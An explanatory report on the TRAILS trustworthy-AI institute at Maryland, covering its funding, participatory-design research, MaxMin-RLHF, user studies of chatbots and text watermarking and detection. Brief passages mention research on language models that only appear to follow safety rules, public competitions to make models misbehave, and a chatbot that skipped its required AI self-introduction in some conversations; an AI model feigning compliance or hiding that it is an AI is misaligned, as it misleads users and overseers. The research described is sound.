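# TRAILS and trustworthy AI research at the University of Maryland

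## What is TRAILS, and who runs and pays for it?

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) is a research partnership of four American universities, led by the University of Maryland, College Park. The other three are George Washington University in Washington, D.C., Morgan State University in Baltimore, and Cornell University in Ithaca, New York. Two federal agencies pay for it: the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. Since 2023, TRAILS computer scientists, engineers, lawyers and social scientists have studied how people affected by AI can help design and govern it.

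Maryland's computer scientists are also known for more technical work on hiding recognizable patterns in AI-generated text, detecting AI-generated text and images, and attacking and defending AI models. Many of these researchers belong to TRAILS, but some of their best-known results predate the institute or had other funders.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust. Hal Daumé III, the Maryland computer scientist who directs TRAILS, adds in the TRAILS interview *Hal Daumé III is a Language Person* that trust requires the person to have something to lose. For example, someone who uses Google Maps trusts it not to send the car into a river.

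Daumé also thinks that trust rarely rests on the technology alone. He gives the example of a driver on the highway as an 18-wheel truck passes. The driver knows nothing about the trucker, but knows that truckers need licenses, that the truck is insured and has a phone number for complaints, and that regulations cover how manufacturers build it. Society took decades to put these safeguards in place, and Daumé argues that AI needs an equivalent.

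People can trust a system too much or too little. A driver overtrusts a navigation app by following it past warning signs onto a flooded road, and undertrusts it by ignoring its correct warning about a closed bridge because it was wrong once last year. In the University of Maryland's announcement of the institute, *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Daumé said that overtrust can lead people and organizations to give up power to systems that do not serve their interests, while undertrust keeps people away from systems that would help them. The stated goal was to make people's trust in a system match how trustworthy it is.

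That is a different goal from getting people to trust AI more, and TRAILS has not always distinguished between the two. On its George Washington site, TRAILS promises research that "over time will increase trust in AI". More trust would be a bad outcome wherever the AI works poorly. Katie Shilton, a Maryland professor of information who helps lead the institute, was more careful in UMIACS's *What Is Participatory Design in AI?* (2026), saying "we can't control whether people trust AI or not".

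TRAILS's central claim, stated on its home page, is that AI systems can have no trust or accountability without the participation of diverse stakeholders. Participation here means involving people beyond the development team in designing, testing or governing a system. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, and Daumé's own truck example counts against it, since very few drivers ever helped make trucking rules. Drivers can vote in the political process that produces those rules, but if that counts as participation, the term covers far more than inviting people into the design of a product. Evidence is needed to settle whether participation in that narrower sense makes systems more trustworthy, or people more trusting.

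### The founding and the research program

The university announced TRAILS on May 4, 2023. That day, NSF added seven National AI Research Institutes, at a cost of $140 million, after two earlier rounds of awards. NSF listed TRAILS under the theme of trustworthy AI.

According to TRAILS's *Research*, Maryland contributes machine learning and the study of how technology and its social setting affect each other, George Washington contributes law, policy and systems engineering, and Morgan State contributes education and experience in working with diverse communities. Cornell has a smaller role, built around Valerie Reyna, a professor of human development who studies judgment and decision-making. The founding partners outside the universities included Arthur AI, Checkstep, the DataedX Group, FinRegLab and Techstars. NIST helps fund TRAILS, and its staff were also meant to work with the institute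 on measures, benchmarks, test beds and certification methods because, as NIST's then director, Laurie Locascio, said at the launch, the ability to measure trustworthiness "is limited".

TRAILS divides its research into four programs, which it calls thrusts:

| Thrust | What it works on | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Participatory design | AI that fits the values and interests of diverse groups, especially groups that developers have left out | Katie Shilton, Maryland |
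| Methods and metrics | Algorithms and measures that reflect those values and help people understand what a system does | Tom Goldstein, Maryland |
| Sense-making | How people make sense of AI systems, and when reliability, fairness and transparency lead to appropriate trust | David Broniatowski, George Washington |
| Participatory governance | How policymakers can foster trust, accountability and wider participation | Susan Ariel Aaronson, George Washington |

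These four people led the thrusts when TRAILS was founded, and it still listed them as leads in May 2026. Daumé has been director from the start. TRAILS's *People* lists Broniatowski as deputy director, Reyna as head of the Cornell site, and Darren Cambridge as managing director. Virginia Byrne, a professor of higher education, heads the Morgan State site and leads projects on AI in education that cut across all four thrusts.

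According to the grant's public summary, the sense-making researchers planned to run experiments and use psychometric techniques, the kind of carefully built questionnaires psychologists use to measure attitudes. The governance group planned to have ethnographers observe the institute and its partners to see how technical choices affect governance. The summary also lists two areas of application: systems that spread information, such as social media platforms, and energy-intensive systems, such as autonomous machines.

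In August 2026, *TRAILS Awards More Than $515K for Trustworthy AI Research*, from the University of Maryland's computer science department, described the institute as "co-led" by Maryland and George Washington University. The award formally belongs to Maryland, which also has the director. But George Washington has the deputy director and two of the four thrust leads, so "co-led" is a fair description of how the work is divided.

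### The money

The $20 million is a five-year total, which the government commits in steps. HigherGov's federal awards database entry, *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, lists the funding as NSF award 2229885, a cooperative agreement, which is a form of grant in which the agency stays involved in the work. The award runs from June 1, 2023 to May 31, 2028. NSF first obligated (legally committed) $2.25 million, and the total had reached $17,190,049 by September 10, 2025.

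That is about 86% of the announced $20 million, obligated less than halfway through the term. If the full amount passes through this award, about $2.8 million had yet to be obligated at that date. An obligation is a promise to pay, so the figure does not measure how much the universities had spent.

Whether NSF will renew TRAILS after May 2028 is undecided. Renewal is not automatic, and NSF's decisions about other institutes in the same program can't be used to predict this one. In 2025, NSF did not renew AI2ES, an institute led from the University of Oklahoma that applied AI to weather, climate and coastal oceanography. AI2ES had received roughly $20 million over five years. Its director, Amy McGovern, said in FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* that the decision "destroys AI2ES". NSF gave no clear reason, but it praised the early institutes and said that further awards remained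 possible, "subject to appropriations". It did renew another institute with $20 million, as NSF's *AI Institute for Student AI Teaming* shows, and it has set up new ones, including an institute on AI assistants at Brown University.

Politics may matter too. FedScoop reported that the second Trump administration had scaled back NSF's grants and prohibited funding for research that conflicts with its agenda, including work on diversity, equity and inclusion. When TRAILS began, it explicitly committed to "communities whose voices have previously been marginalized". In July 2026, the matching sentence on the George Washington site mentioned "communities" without the words about marginalized voices, and the site listed "equal opportunities for all Americans to shape and benefit from AI" as an aim. It is unclear whether the funding rules prompted the new wording.

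### TRAILS on campus

TRAILS grew out of work that Maryland was already paying for. In April 2023, a month before the federal announcement, the university launched a center for Values-Centered AI with $700,000 of its own seed money. Daumé led that as well, with Shilton, the philosopher John Horty and the information scientist Vanessa Frias-Martinez. As UMIACS's *Grand Challenges Grant Launches Values-Centered AI Initiative* (2023) explained, the center meant to start with education and transportation, and one of its concerns was how to collect data that accurately represent a community's values. (UMIACS is the University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies, which provides administrative support to both the center and TRAILS.)

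A year later, the university launched a much broader body, the Artificial Intelligence Interdisciplinary Institute at Maryland, or AIM. Its job is to coordinate AI teaching and research across the campus: new majors and minors, courses for students in every field, a computing cluster, professorships and research funding. More than 100 faculty members were already studying or teaching AI when it opened, according to Maryland Today's *UMD Launches Institute Focused on Ethical AI Development*. Daumé became its first director. He still held both posts in August 2026, when Ventsias (2026) reported in *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition for Trustworthy AI Research* on the latest small grants that TRAILS makes to its own members.

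The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) is a university-affiliated research center of the Department of Defense that serves the military and the intelligence agencies. Part of its work is AI assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system will behave as intended in the setting where someone plans to use it. This overlaps with the TRAILS question of whether a system deserves trust. The main difference is that ARLIS works for the institutions that deploy AI, while TRAILS set out to work with the communities AI affects.

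Three research groups in the computer science department account for much of Maryland's technical reputation in this field, and TRAILS lists all three group heads as faculty. Tom Goldstein, who leads the methods thrust, works on machine learning, optimization and computer vision. His group developed a watermark for AI-generated text before TRAILS existed. Soheil Feizi studies the reliability of AI models and of detectors for machine-written text. Furong Huang tests whether models behave safely outside the narrow conditions of a standard evaluation, and also works on robots.

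TRAILS members also have other funding. Feizi has a $1 million award for research on reasoning models, and Daumé has a grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, according to its *Hal Daumé III*. A Maryland paper is therefore a TRAILS result only if it credits the TRAILS award, which authors normally do in their acknowledgments.

### The NIST consortium

The university's other formal tie to NIST dates from February 2024, when it joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC). This group of companies, universities, government bodies and civil society organizations advised NIST on how to test AI and make it safer. It began with more than 200 members, and NIST (2024) listed Maryland among them. TRAILS and ARLIS jointly led the university's participation. Craig Lawrence, then interim director of ARLIS, hoped the laboratory could help coordinate AI assurance across the federal government.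 The university signed a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a contract that lets a federal agency and an outside partner share staff, equipment and intellectual property.

Members supply the consortium with expertise, for instance in measurement, security or psychometrics. They can also offer models, data, computing infrastructure, or rooms for workshops. (Since October 2026 the membership page of NIST has asked for skills in "Super Intelligence Metrology" and the like. The federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence, as Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, explains, although some experts find it more aspirational than accurate. The consortium's subject is the same.)

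On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and changed its scope. The group would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote AI developed in the United States. FedScoop saw this as another step in a trend away from safety. The new name and stated aims fit that description, but the work plan fits it less well, because three of the six task groups cover risks or security. One restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security, one builds tools for assessing AI's risks, and one looks at misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and vulnerability to attack. The other three deal with testing standards, evaluation methods and documentation.

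TRAILS probably fits the consortium less closely than it used to. In 2024 Daumé expected the institute's mission of an AI practice "driven by ethics, human rights and a diversity of input" to align well with the consortium's activities. Adoption and American technological leadership are different priorities from these. The measurement work, however, is close to what NIST and TRAILS planned in 2023 to do together.

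Existing members did not have to reapply, but they did have to sign an amendment to their agreements. In its *AI Consortium FAQs* from late July 2026, NIST said that it had sent drafts to all original members with active agreements and expected work to resume in earnest in August. No public record shows whether Maryland signed. The best available evidence is the member list that NIST updated on October 20, 2026, which includes the University of Maryland, College Park, along with Cornell and, as a separate entry, TRAILS at George Washington. NIST has clearly revised the list, which has about 190 names, down from more than 280, and no longer includes Stanford or the University of Pittsburgh, both members in 2024. Maryland's place on it therefore suggests that the university stayed in the consortium. The university may never announce this, because the amendment limits members to a fixed statement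 about their participation.

### Daumé's view of AI risk

In the interview on trust, from shortly after OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023, Daumé said that if he could change one thing, he would get people to stop worrying about "autonomous AI systems" and think more about building systems that help people. He prefers the term augmented intelligence. He argues that a designer who wants to prove a machine is intelligent will try to automate a whole task, while one who wants to help has to find out what people need, which parts of the work they dislike, and which parts they would rather keep.

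Daumé also rejected the idea that AI might escape control and threaten humanity. He saw "zero evidence" that anything like that was close, and pointed to people whom AI systems were already harming. He worried about people using AI for deepfakes, misinformation and hacking, which he summed up as "a bad guy with an AI, not bad AI." He agreed with the other side on one point, that today's systems leave too much unspecified. For example, someone who asks an image generator for a wintry scene with a fireplace won't mind if it adds a cat, but may well mind if it adds a naked person. Nobody can spell out every such expectation in advance, and Daumé accepted that getting machines to respect them is a real problem, which others call alignment.

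The advice to build AI that helps people is sound whether or not rogue AI is a serious prospect. The forecast is weaker, because it relied on what machines could do in 2023. "We can barely get a robot arm to pick up a plate," Daumé said then. By the spring of 2026, TRAILS was publicizing its own researchers' work on robots for complex household tasks. Not everyone at the institute treats misbehaving AI as a distraction, either. Huang has a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy to find out when language models only appear to follow their safety rules, according to TRAILS's *Huang Awarded Open Philanthropy Grant to Study Evasive AI Behavior*.

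## What has TRAILS learned about participation, trust and governance?

In a UMIACS video, Katie Shilton restated TRAILS's central claim, calling participation one of the key components required for people to trust AI. The institute's main study of the question, *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks* (2025), is more cautious. In it, the graduate student María Isabel Magaña Arango and Shilton reviewed 95 participatory projects from around the world and called the relationship between participation and trustworthiness "complex and unproven".

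### The review of 95 projects

Magaña Arango and Shilton searched Google and YouTube as well as Google Scholar, because many participatory projects never lead to an academic paper. They looked in English and Spanish for material from 2017 to 2024. A project qualified if people outside the core research team had helped to develop, design, evaluate, audit or govern an AI system. They ended the search when further projects stopped adding a new region, theory, method or form of participation.

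That stopping rule makes the collection useful for showing variety but poorly suited to measuring how common anything is. North America and Europe account for 52% of the projects. Asia has eight, Africa seven, Latin America six and Oceania four, and another 14 span several regions. These figures leave about seven projects unplaced. The skew may reflect where the work happens, but Magaña Arango and Shilton acknowledge that searching in only two languages probably contributed to it.

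The most common methods were workshops or working groups (14%) and interviews (12%), ahead of crowdsourcing (7%) and surveys (4%). Designers used most of these methods long before AI. Participatory design goes back to Scandinavia in the early 1970s, where trade unions wanted workers to have a say in the computer systems arriving in their workplaces.

AI creates work that outsiders can share with engineers, which Magaña Arango and Shilton call "shared tasks". Outsiders can help decide what problem a system should solve, choose and label its data, tune the model, design its interface, audit its results, or decide whether to adopt it. In the WeBuildAI project, for example, participants helped the charity 412 Food Rescue build an algorithm that assigns deliveries of donated food. They scored the factors the algorithm should weigh, then viewed visualizations of the resulting models and picked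 the one closest to their beliefs. In another project, first responders labeled social media posts about Hurricane Dorian and checked a classifier's accuracy in real time.

Each shared task could affect both trust and trustworthiness. Someone who helps label data learns what the data leave out, and so has better grounds for deciding when to rely on the system. The developers learn which uses of data people find unacceptable, and can change the system. This argument is plausible, but the review did not measure whether either effect occurred. Magaña Arango and Shilton also point out that people who take part may come to trust a system for good reasons, but that their trust may reach the wider public only indirectly, so building public trust through participation takes a lot of resources.

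Two later TRAILS projects could supply some of the missing evidence. One, which TRAILS (2025) announced in its third round of small grants, will run public competitions to make AI models misbehave and study how taking part changes people's trust. In the other, Shilton and Magaña Arango plan to create success metrics for participatory AI, without which it is hard to say which of the 95 projects worked.

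### Participation for show

Companies can also invite people in merely to look inclusive, which critics call participation washing. Magaña Arango and Shilton accept that this happens and want projects to report who took part, how much power they had, and which design decisions they shared in. Looking at specific tasks helps because choosing how an algorithm weighs two goals is a much bigger role than attending a workshop. But a company can report its consultations honestly and still ignore the advice.

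Outside critics think this is typical. An opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, cites a review of 80 participatory initiatives, most of which only consulted communities on narrow details. The piece also argues that participation usually fades after launch, when control returns to whoever built or commissioned the system.

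In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) found a somewhat different pattern in 131 records, which combined the TRAILS collection with other cases. Participation was most common in defining the problem, evaluation and governance, and less common in developing or training models. Governance was common partly because one aim in choosing the extra cases was to cover more governance projects, such as public registers of the algorithms that cities use. Neither study can show how much influence participants typically have across AI development as a whole.

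### Who is harmed, and how?

Researchers use "participation" to mean different things, and Daumé had earlier helped criticize another field for similar vagueness. In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas, Daumé and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The papers' reasons for studying bias were often vague or inconsistent, and did not explain what was wrong with the systems' behavior, even though calling a system biased is a moral judgment. The methods for measuring or reducing bias were also poorly matched to the stated reasons and did not draw on relevant research from other fields.

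According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, papers on the same task worked with different notions of bias and so proposed different remedies. For instance, one team might count how often a translation system assumes that a doctor is a man, while another measures how badly a system understands speakers of a minority dialect. Both could report a "bias score", but the scores would measure different harms to different people.

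Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to study how language relates to social hierarchies, to state which system behaviors are harmful, to whom and why, and to center their work on the experience of affected communities, including the power that technologists hold over them. The last request is close to the program that TRAILS adopted three years later. The survey makes a good case that the research was muddled, but it covers papers, so it can't show whether developers who follow the advice build better systems.

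### Serving people who disagree

Asking affected people what they want does not settle what to build, because they may want different things. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training language models on human preferences, can hide these differences. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices by giving each answer a single score, then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), which Maryland's Furong Huang co-wrote, proves that a single reward model cannot fully align a language model with groups whose preferences differ.

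Suppose that 80 people out of 100 like short answers and 20 want detail. They rate three styles of answer out of 10, in this invented example:

| Style | Majority (80 people) | Minority (20 people) | Average | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 1 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Short, then details | 8 | 7 | 7.8 | 7 |
| Long | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 2 |

80 of 100 people choose a short answer over either alternative. A standard reward model trained on one of these comparisons would score the short answer higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.4 points. Training then pushes the language model toward short answers for everyone, so the other 20 people get almost none of the answers they want.

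The MaxMin method uses a separate reward for each group and trains the model to raise the lowest one. If R_g(π) is the average reward that group g gives to the answers of model π, the developer looks for the π whose smallest R_g(π) is as large as possible. In the example, the method chooses a short answer followed by details, because its lower rating, 7, is higher than the lower rating of any other answer. This choice reduces the majority's rating by two points and raises the minority's by six.

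This protects minorities, but the rule ignores group size. If the minority were one person in a thousand, the majority would still have to give up its two points. The ratings also have to mean the same thing in each group, and someone, or some algorithm, has to decide which groups exist. The experiments in *MaxMin-RLHF* used robot navigation tasks and two language models, GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, that are very small by current standards. The method gives minorities more weight in training but no say over the rule.

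### The seed grants

TRAILS funds much of its new work through seed grants, small awards that let a team gather first results before seeking larger funding elsewhere. UMIACS's *TRAILS AI Institute Announces First Round of Seed Funding* (2024) describes the first round, and Ventsias's *New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech* (2024) describes the second. The third round came in July 2025. The fourth came in August 2026 (Ventsias, 2026).

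| Announced | Grants | Total | Some of the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 8 | Just over $1.5 million | Quit-smoking chatbots, robots for families of autistic children, how users judge machine translations |
| September 2024 | 5 | $685,000 | AI health misinformation, safer autonomous vehicles, AI tools for teaching music, art and physical education |
| July 2025 | 7 | Just over $750,000 | Public testing of AI models, copyright law, wildfire evacuation |
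| August 2026 | 5 | Just over $515,000 | Trust after AI failures, a public health AI certificate, AI in local government |

The 25 grants come to about $3.45 million, equal to roughly 17% of the institute's $20 million federal award. At least one team has found much more money elsewhere. Its work on AI tools for teaching led to a series of grants, including $4.5 million from the Gates and Walton foundations to improve AI for math instruction. (TRAILS credits this to the first round, but the date and description it gives match a project from the second.)

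TRAILS also made 11 Broader Impact Awards of up to $25,000 each in March 2026, for outreach to schools, libraries, families and small organizations.

### Two completed user studies

TRAILS funded a study of a chatbot meant to help people quit smoking, according to George Washington University's *AI Powered Chatbot Shows Promise in Smoking Cessation* (2025). The study, *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025), recruited 23 smokers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each smoker set a quit date and received one or two automated text messages a day. They could also text questions to the chatbot, BeFreeBot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to act as a counselor and given it official guidance on quitting.

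Sixteen of the 23 people enrolled texted the chatbot at least once. After four weeks, 12 of the 17 people who answered the question said they trusted its responses, and 11 of 19 found it helpful. Seven people, or 30% of those enrolled, said they hadn't smoked in the past week.

That last figure is weak evidence of the chatbot's effect, because the study had no control group and everyone also received the automated messages. Earlier programs of that kind had doubled people's chances of quitting. Veeva's *ChatGPT supported text messaging program for smoking cessation* describes a randomized trial that Abroms has since registered, with a planned 150 participants. One group gets the messages and the chatbot, and the other gets only the messages, so the trial can isolate what the chatbot adds.

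The pilot is more informative about trust because Abroms and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot was trustworthy. They found that none of its 328 responses contradicted the national guidelines on quitting and only four were off topic. So people's trust was mostly well placed, at least in this small sample. However, the team that checked the responses overlapped with the team that built the chatbot. Also, in nine of 16 conversations the chatbot did not follow its instruction to begin by introducing itself as an AI counselor, although participants had received an introduction when they enrolled.

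The other study found a less comfortable relationship between trust and accuracy. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 11 blind people, four totally blind and seven legally blind, who used Be My AI, a phone feature that describes photos and answers questions about them. Each participant tried five tasks in a laboratory, used the feature at home for 10 days, and then gave an interview. The study collected 418 interactions, 363 of them from daily life. TRAILS paid for part of the research.

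Be My AI's responses were too long. In daily life, the median interaction contained 10 words from the user and 160 from the app. Users could not attach a question to their first photo, so they often had to sit through a general description before they could ask it. Six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation. One wanted a "hurry" button for moments such as checking a shirt for stains on the way out. Several asked for better help with aiming the camera, since the app's advice was mostly generic, such as holding the phone steady.

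Users rated most interactions with the app as successful, although TRAILS publicized the study under a headline saying that the app's AI "eyes" fall short, which is fair as a comment on the design. At least 286 of the 363 interactions in daily life, or 79%, gave people what they needed, usually after a short exchange. Another 53 were short failures, often because the photo missed the relevant detail. The remaining 24 were long efforts with mixed results, including one in which a woman went through 10 rounds to find the ranch dressing in her refrigerator.

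These success rates may be too high, because they rely on reports from users, who couldn't always spot errors. One participant knew the app had misread the date on a bag of salad, because the salad couldn't be that old. Others accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which were hard to check. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that people were more careful when the stakes were high, and some asked a sighted person for help with medication. That is sensible, but users may still trust the app too much in routine tasks that are hard to check.

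The participants also disagreed with one another. A man who had lost his sight later in life wanted exact shades of blue, while a woman blind from birth wanted only broad colors. An app that remembered each person's preferences could satisfy both, without the compromise that the groups in the MaxMin example need. Be My AI did not keep such preferences between sessions.

Neither study tested TRAILS's central claim. Participants tried systems that other people had designed, and neither study compared those systems with a version designed by users. A later TRAILS project came closer to shared design. The University of Maryland's *TRAILS Summer Fellows Develop Technology to Enhance Reliability in AI Responses* describes a summer fellowship in which blind and low-vision people helped shape VerifAI, an app that runs extra checks on its answers and can ask for a clearer photo. Comparing an app like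 this with a conventional one would be a useful test of whether participation makes AI more trustworthy.

### Education at Morgan State

Morgan State faculty lead five of the 11 Broader Impact Awards, and Virginia Byrne co-leads a sixth with Maryland's Sarah McGrew. Byrne and McGrew will work with middle and high school social studies teachers on lessons about judging AI-generated text and media, according to the University of Maryland's *TRAILS Announces 11 Broader Impact Awards to Cultivate Next Generation*. In another project, young children will learn to read with an AI tutor and a human educator, who will give emotional support to four children at a time. The team plans to measure reading gains and trust in the tutor.

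Robin Butler and Vishnu Kumar of Morgan State and Hassanatu Blake of Maryland are creating a four-course certificate on using AI responsibly in public health. Students will help plan the courses, and the team will study how this affects their trust in AI and understanding of it, according to the University of Maryland. The effect on trust will need careful interpretation, because students who learn more about AI may have good reason to trust some systems less.

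### Explanations and policy at George Washington

David Broniatowski and Cornell's Valerie Reyna study what people take away from information about AI. Their second-round grant funded research on how people interpret false health information from AI systems, and whether they trust it differently from information from humans. In their latest project, they will use reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to study why people react differently to the same failure. They plan to test whether explanations that fit people's values restore trust better than technical detail.

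This research could help institutions explain failures in terms that people understand. It could also help a company win back trust without fixing anything. To distinguish these two outcomes, the experiments would need to vary the system's reliability as well as the explanation.

Reyna is also studying a related problem in copyright law with her Cornell colleague Sarah Edelson and Robert Brauneis of George Washington University. Copyright cases can depend on whether two works are substantially similar. The team plans three sets of experiments on how potential jurors judge similarity in overall meaning and feel, which psychologists call gist, compared with similarity in surface details. As with the work on AI failures, TRAILS has announced the design but not yet the results.

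Susan Ariel Aaronson's governance group wants policymakers to draw more on research and the public's views. TRAILS held a conference with the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub on gaps in the rules for data used in large language models. In 2024, Aaronson and Broniatowski received a grant to build a prototype website where policymakers could search plain summaries of TRAILS research, and to test whether they found it useful.

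The 95-project review offers some evidence on how governments involve the public. Canada used working groups, workshops with companies, public comment periods, meetings with entrepreneurs, and seminars with activists and citizens. Colombia relied on public comments and small groups of experts. Colombia's AI policy website went offline when a new administration took office, and Magaña Arango and Shilton saw project information disappear after leadership changes in other countries too. A consultation may therefore have little lasting effect unless its results become part of law or an agency's routine.

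TRAILS has held workshops and seminars on Capitol Hill, but its grant and award announcements do not name any law, regulation or agency decision that changed because of its work. In its newest governance project, Joseph Dunne of George Washington University, with Shilton and Jwan Khisro of the University of Maryland, will study how local governments in Maryland and Washington, D.C., define trustworthy AI and involve the public when they adopt it. They will then write practical guidance for cities and counties.

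## Can AI-generated text and images be identified?

Software can often identify AI-generated text and images, but much less reliably once someone has altered them to avoid detection. A developer can build a watermark into a model so that everything it produces carries a hidden statistical pattern. A detector can also work without the developer's help by looking for traits typical of AI output. Maryland researchers have built well-known tools of both kinds, and others there have shown how such tools fail.

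### A watermark for text

Tom Goldstein's group published its text watermark in January 2023. The method relies on the way language models write. A model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary that typically holds 50,000 or more. At each step it gives every token a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, add three steps before the draw:

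1. The software converts the previous token into a number and uses that number to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a "red" list, which holds the rest.
3. The software adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.

The model can still choose red tokens, but it chooses green ones more often than expected by chance. Adding 2 to a green token's score multiplies its odds against the red tokens by about 7.4. If γ is 0.25 and every token starts out equally likely, the chance of a green token rises from 25% to 71%. A larger δ makes the pattern stronger but also leads the model to choose worse words.

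Anyone who knows how the software seeds the generator can rebuild the green list for each position and count the green tokens. This doesn't require running the language model, so detection is cheap. The detector then calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where T is the number of tokens checked, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. A writer who knows nothing about the lists should produce about γT green tokens. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation of that count, so z measures how many standard deviations the text is above chance.

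Suppose T is 200 and γ is 0.25. The number of green tokens expected by chance is 50, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A text with 80 green tokens has z = 30/6.1, or about 4.9, which is above the threshold of z = 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest. A text this long needs 75 green tokens to pass that threshold. In theory, 3 in 100,000 human-written texts would pass it.

In one test, with half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, the detector caught 98.4% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens. Most of the passages it missed were predictable, and often the model had reproduced a human text from memory. Predictable text is hard to mark because the model has few plausible tokens to choose from. After "Barack", the next token is almost certainly "Obama". If the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99.9% and it is red, a boost of 2 to all the other tokens still leaves it at about 99.3%.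 The text stays sensible, but that token adds nothing to the watermark. Computer code and famous quotations raise the same problem.

### False positives

The rate of 3 in 100,000 is based on the assumption that the number of green tokens follows a bell curve and that each token is an independent draw. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, tested this on 100,000 Wikipedia texts with 10 secret keys, for a million tests. Earlier checks had used only about 500 unmarked texts. The detector wrongly flagged texts much more often than the theory predicted.

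Repetition caused much of the problem. The same preceding tokens always produce the same green list, so if a phrase happens to be green, the detector counts it as new evidence every time it appears. One Wikipedia text about a genus of insects had so much repeated formatting that it looked heavily watermarked, with a supposed 1 in 10²¹ probability of coincidence.

Fernandez and colleagues replaced the bell curve with the exact binomial distribution and counted each combination of a token and its preceding context only once. (Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already suggested skipping repeats.) With both changes, the real rates matched the theoretical ones almost perfectly for versions that use preceding tokens to choose the list, which showed that the problem was in the test rather than the watermark. Fernandez and colleagues also found that the watermark lowered models' average scores across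 six benchmarks in math, coding and general knowledge, from 20.5 to 19.1 for a small model and from 32.6 to about 32.2 for a larger one.

Even if the false positive rate really is 3 in 100,000, a school system that checked a million human-written essays would make about 30 false accusations. The risk grows if a developer gives each user a separate key so that it can trace a text to an account. With 1,000 keys, each with that false positive rate, a human-written text has roughly a 3% chance of matching at least one. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proposes using some tokens only to detect whether a text has a watermark, and the others to identify the user. With this design, the limit it proves on false positives does not rise with the number of keys.

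### Is detection possible in principle?

Two Maryland groups published apparently opposite answers within weeks of each other in 2023. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, including Soheil Feizi, proved a limit on how well any detector can perform. They measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher "machine" score than a randomly chosen human text. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

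The limit depends on the total variation distance, TV, between human and machine writing. Take any set of texts, such as all those that contain a certain phrase, and compare the probability that a machine's text falls in the set with the probability that a person's does. TV is the largest gap that any set can produce. It is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The theorem states that

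AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest possible difference between the probability that an AI text falls in a given set and the probability that a human text does. The texts a detector flags form such a set, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging this limit on the detection rate over all false positive rates gives the highest possible AUROC, 0.5 + TV − TV²/2. If TV is 0.1, that is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts could then catch at most 11% of AI texts.

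The theorem holds for any two kinds of writing, but the pessimistic conclusion also assumes that TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this with small networks on artificial data and with four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. In both tests, the estimated TV fell as the models grew. The GPT-2 evidence is weak, though, because they sorted the vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation manageable, which can hide differences between the texts. A better model also need not write more like a typical person, because developers train chatbots to be helpful, and this can give them a recognizable style.

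In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, including Furong Huang, accept the theorem but point out that a detector may have more than one text to judge. In an invented example, if 55% of a bot's posts and 45% of a person's contain a certain habit of style, the best guess from one post is right 55% of the time. With 100 independent posts from the same account, the expected counts are 55 for the bot and 45 for the person, and a cutoff at 50 gives the right answer about 84% of the time. With 400 posts and a cutoff at 200, that rises to about 98%.

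In the general version, TV between collections of texts approaches 1 as the collections grow, unless the two kinds of writing are identical. If δ is now the TV between single texts, the number of texts needed for an AUROC of ε grows in proportion to (1/δ²) × log(1/(1−ε)). Halving δ therefore quadruples the number of texts needed. Longer texts help for the same reason. In one experiment with a simple classifier, judging two texts together instead of one raised AUROC from 73% to 97%.

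Both results can be true because Sadasivan and colleagues limit how well a detector can perform on one text of a given length, while Chakraborty and colleagues show how much additional text can improve detection. The simplest result from Chakraborty and colleagues assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same source. They also prove a version for related samples, such as sentences on one topic, but it requires more samples. An account on which a person and a bot take turns would violate the single-source assumption.

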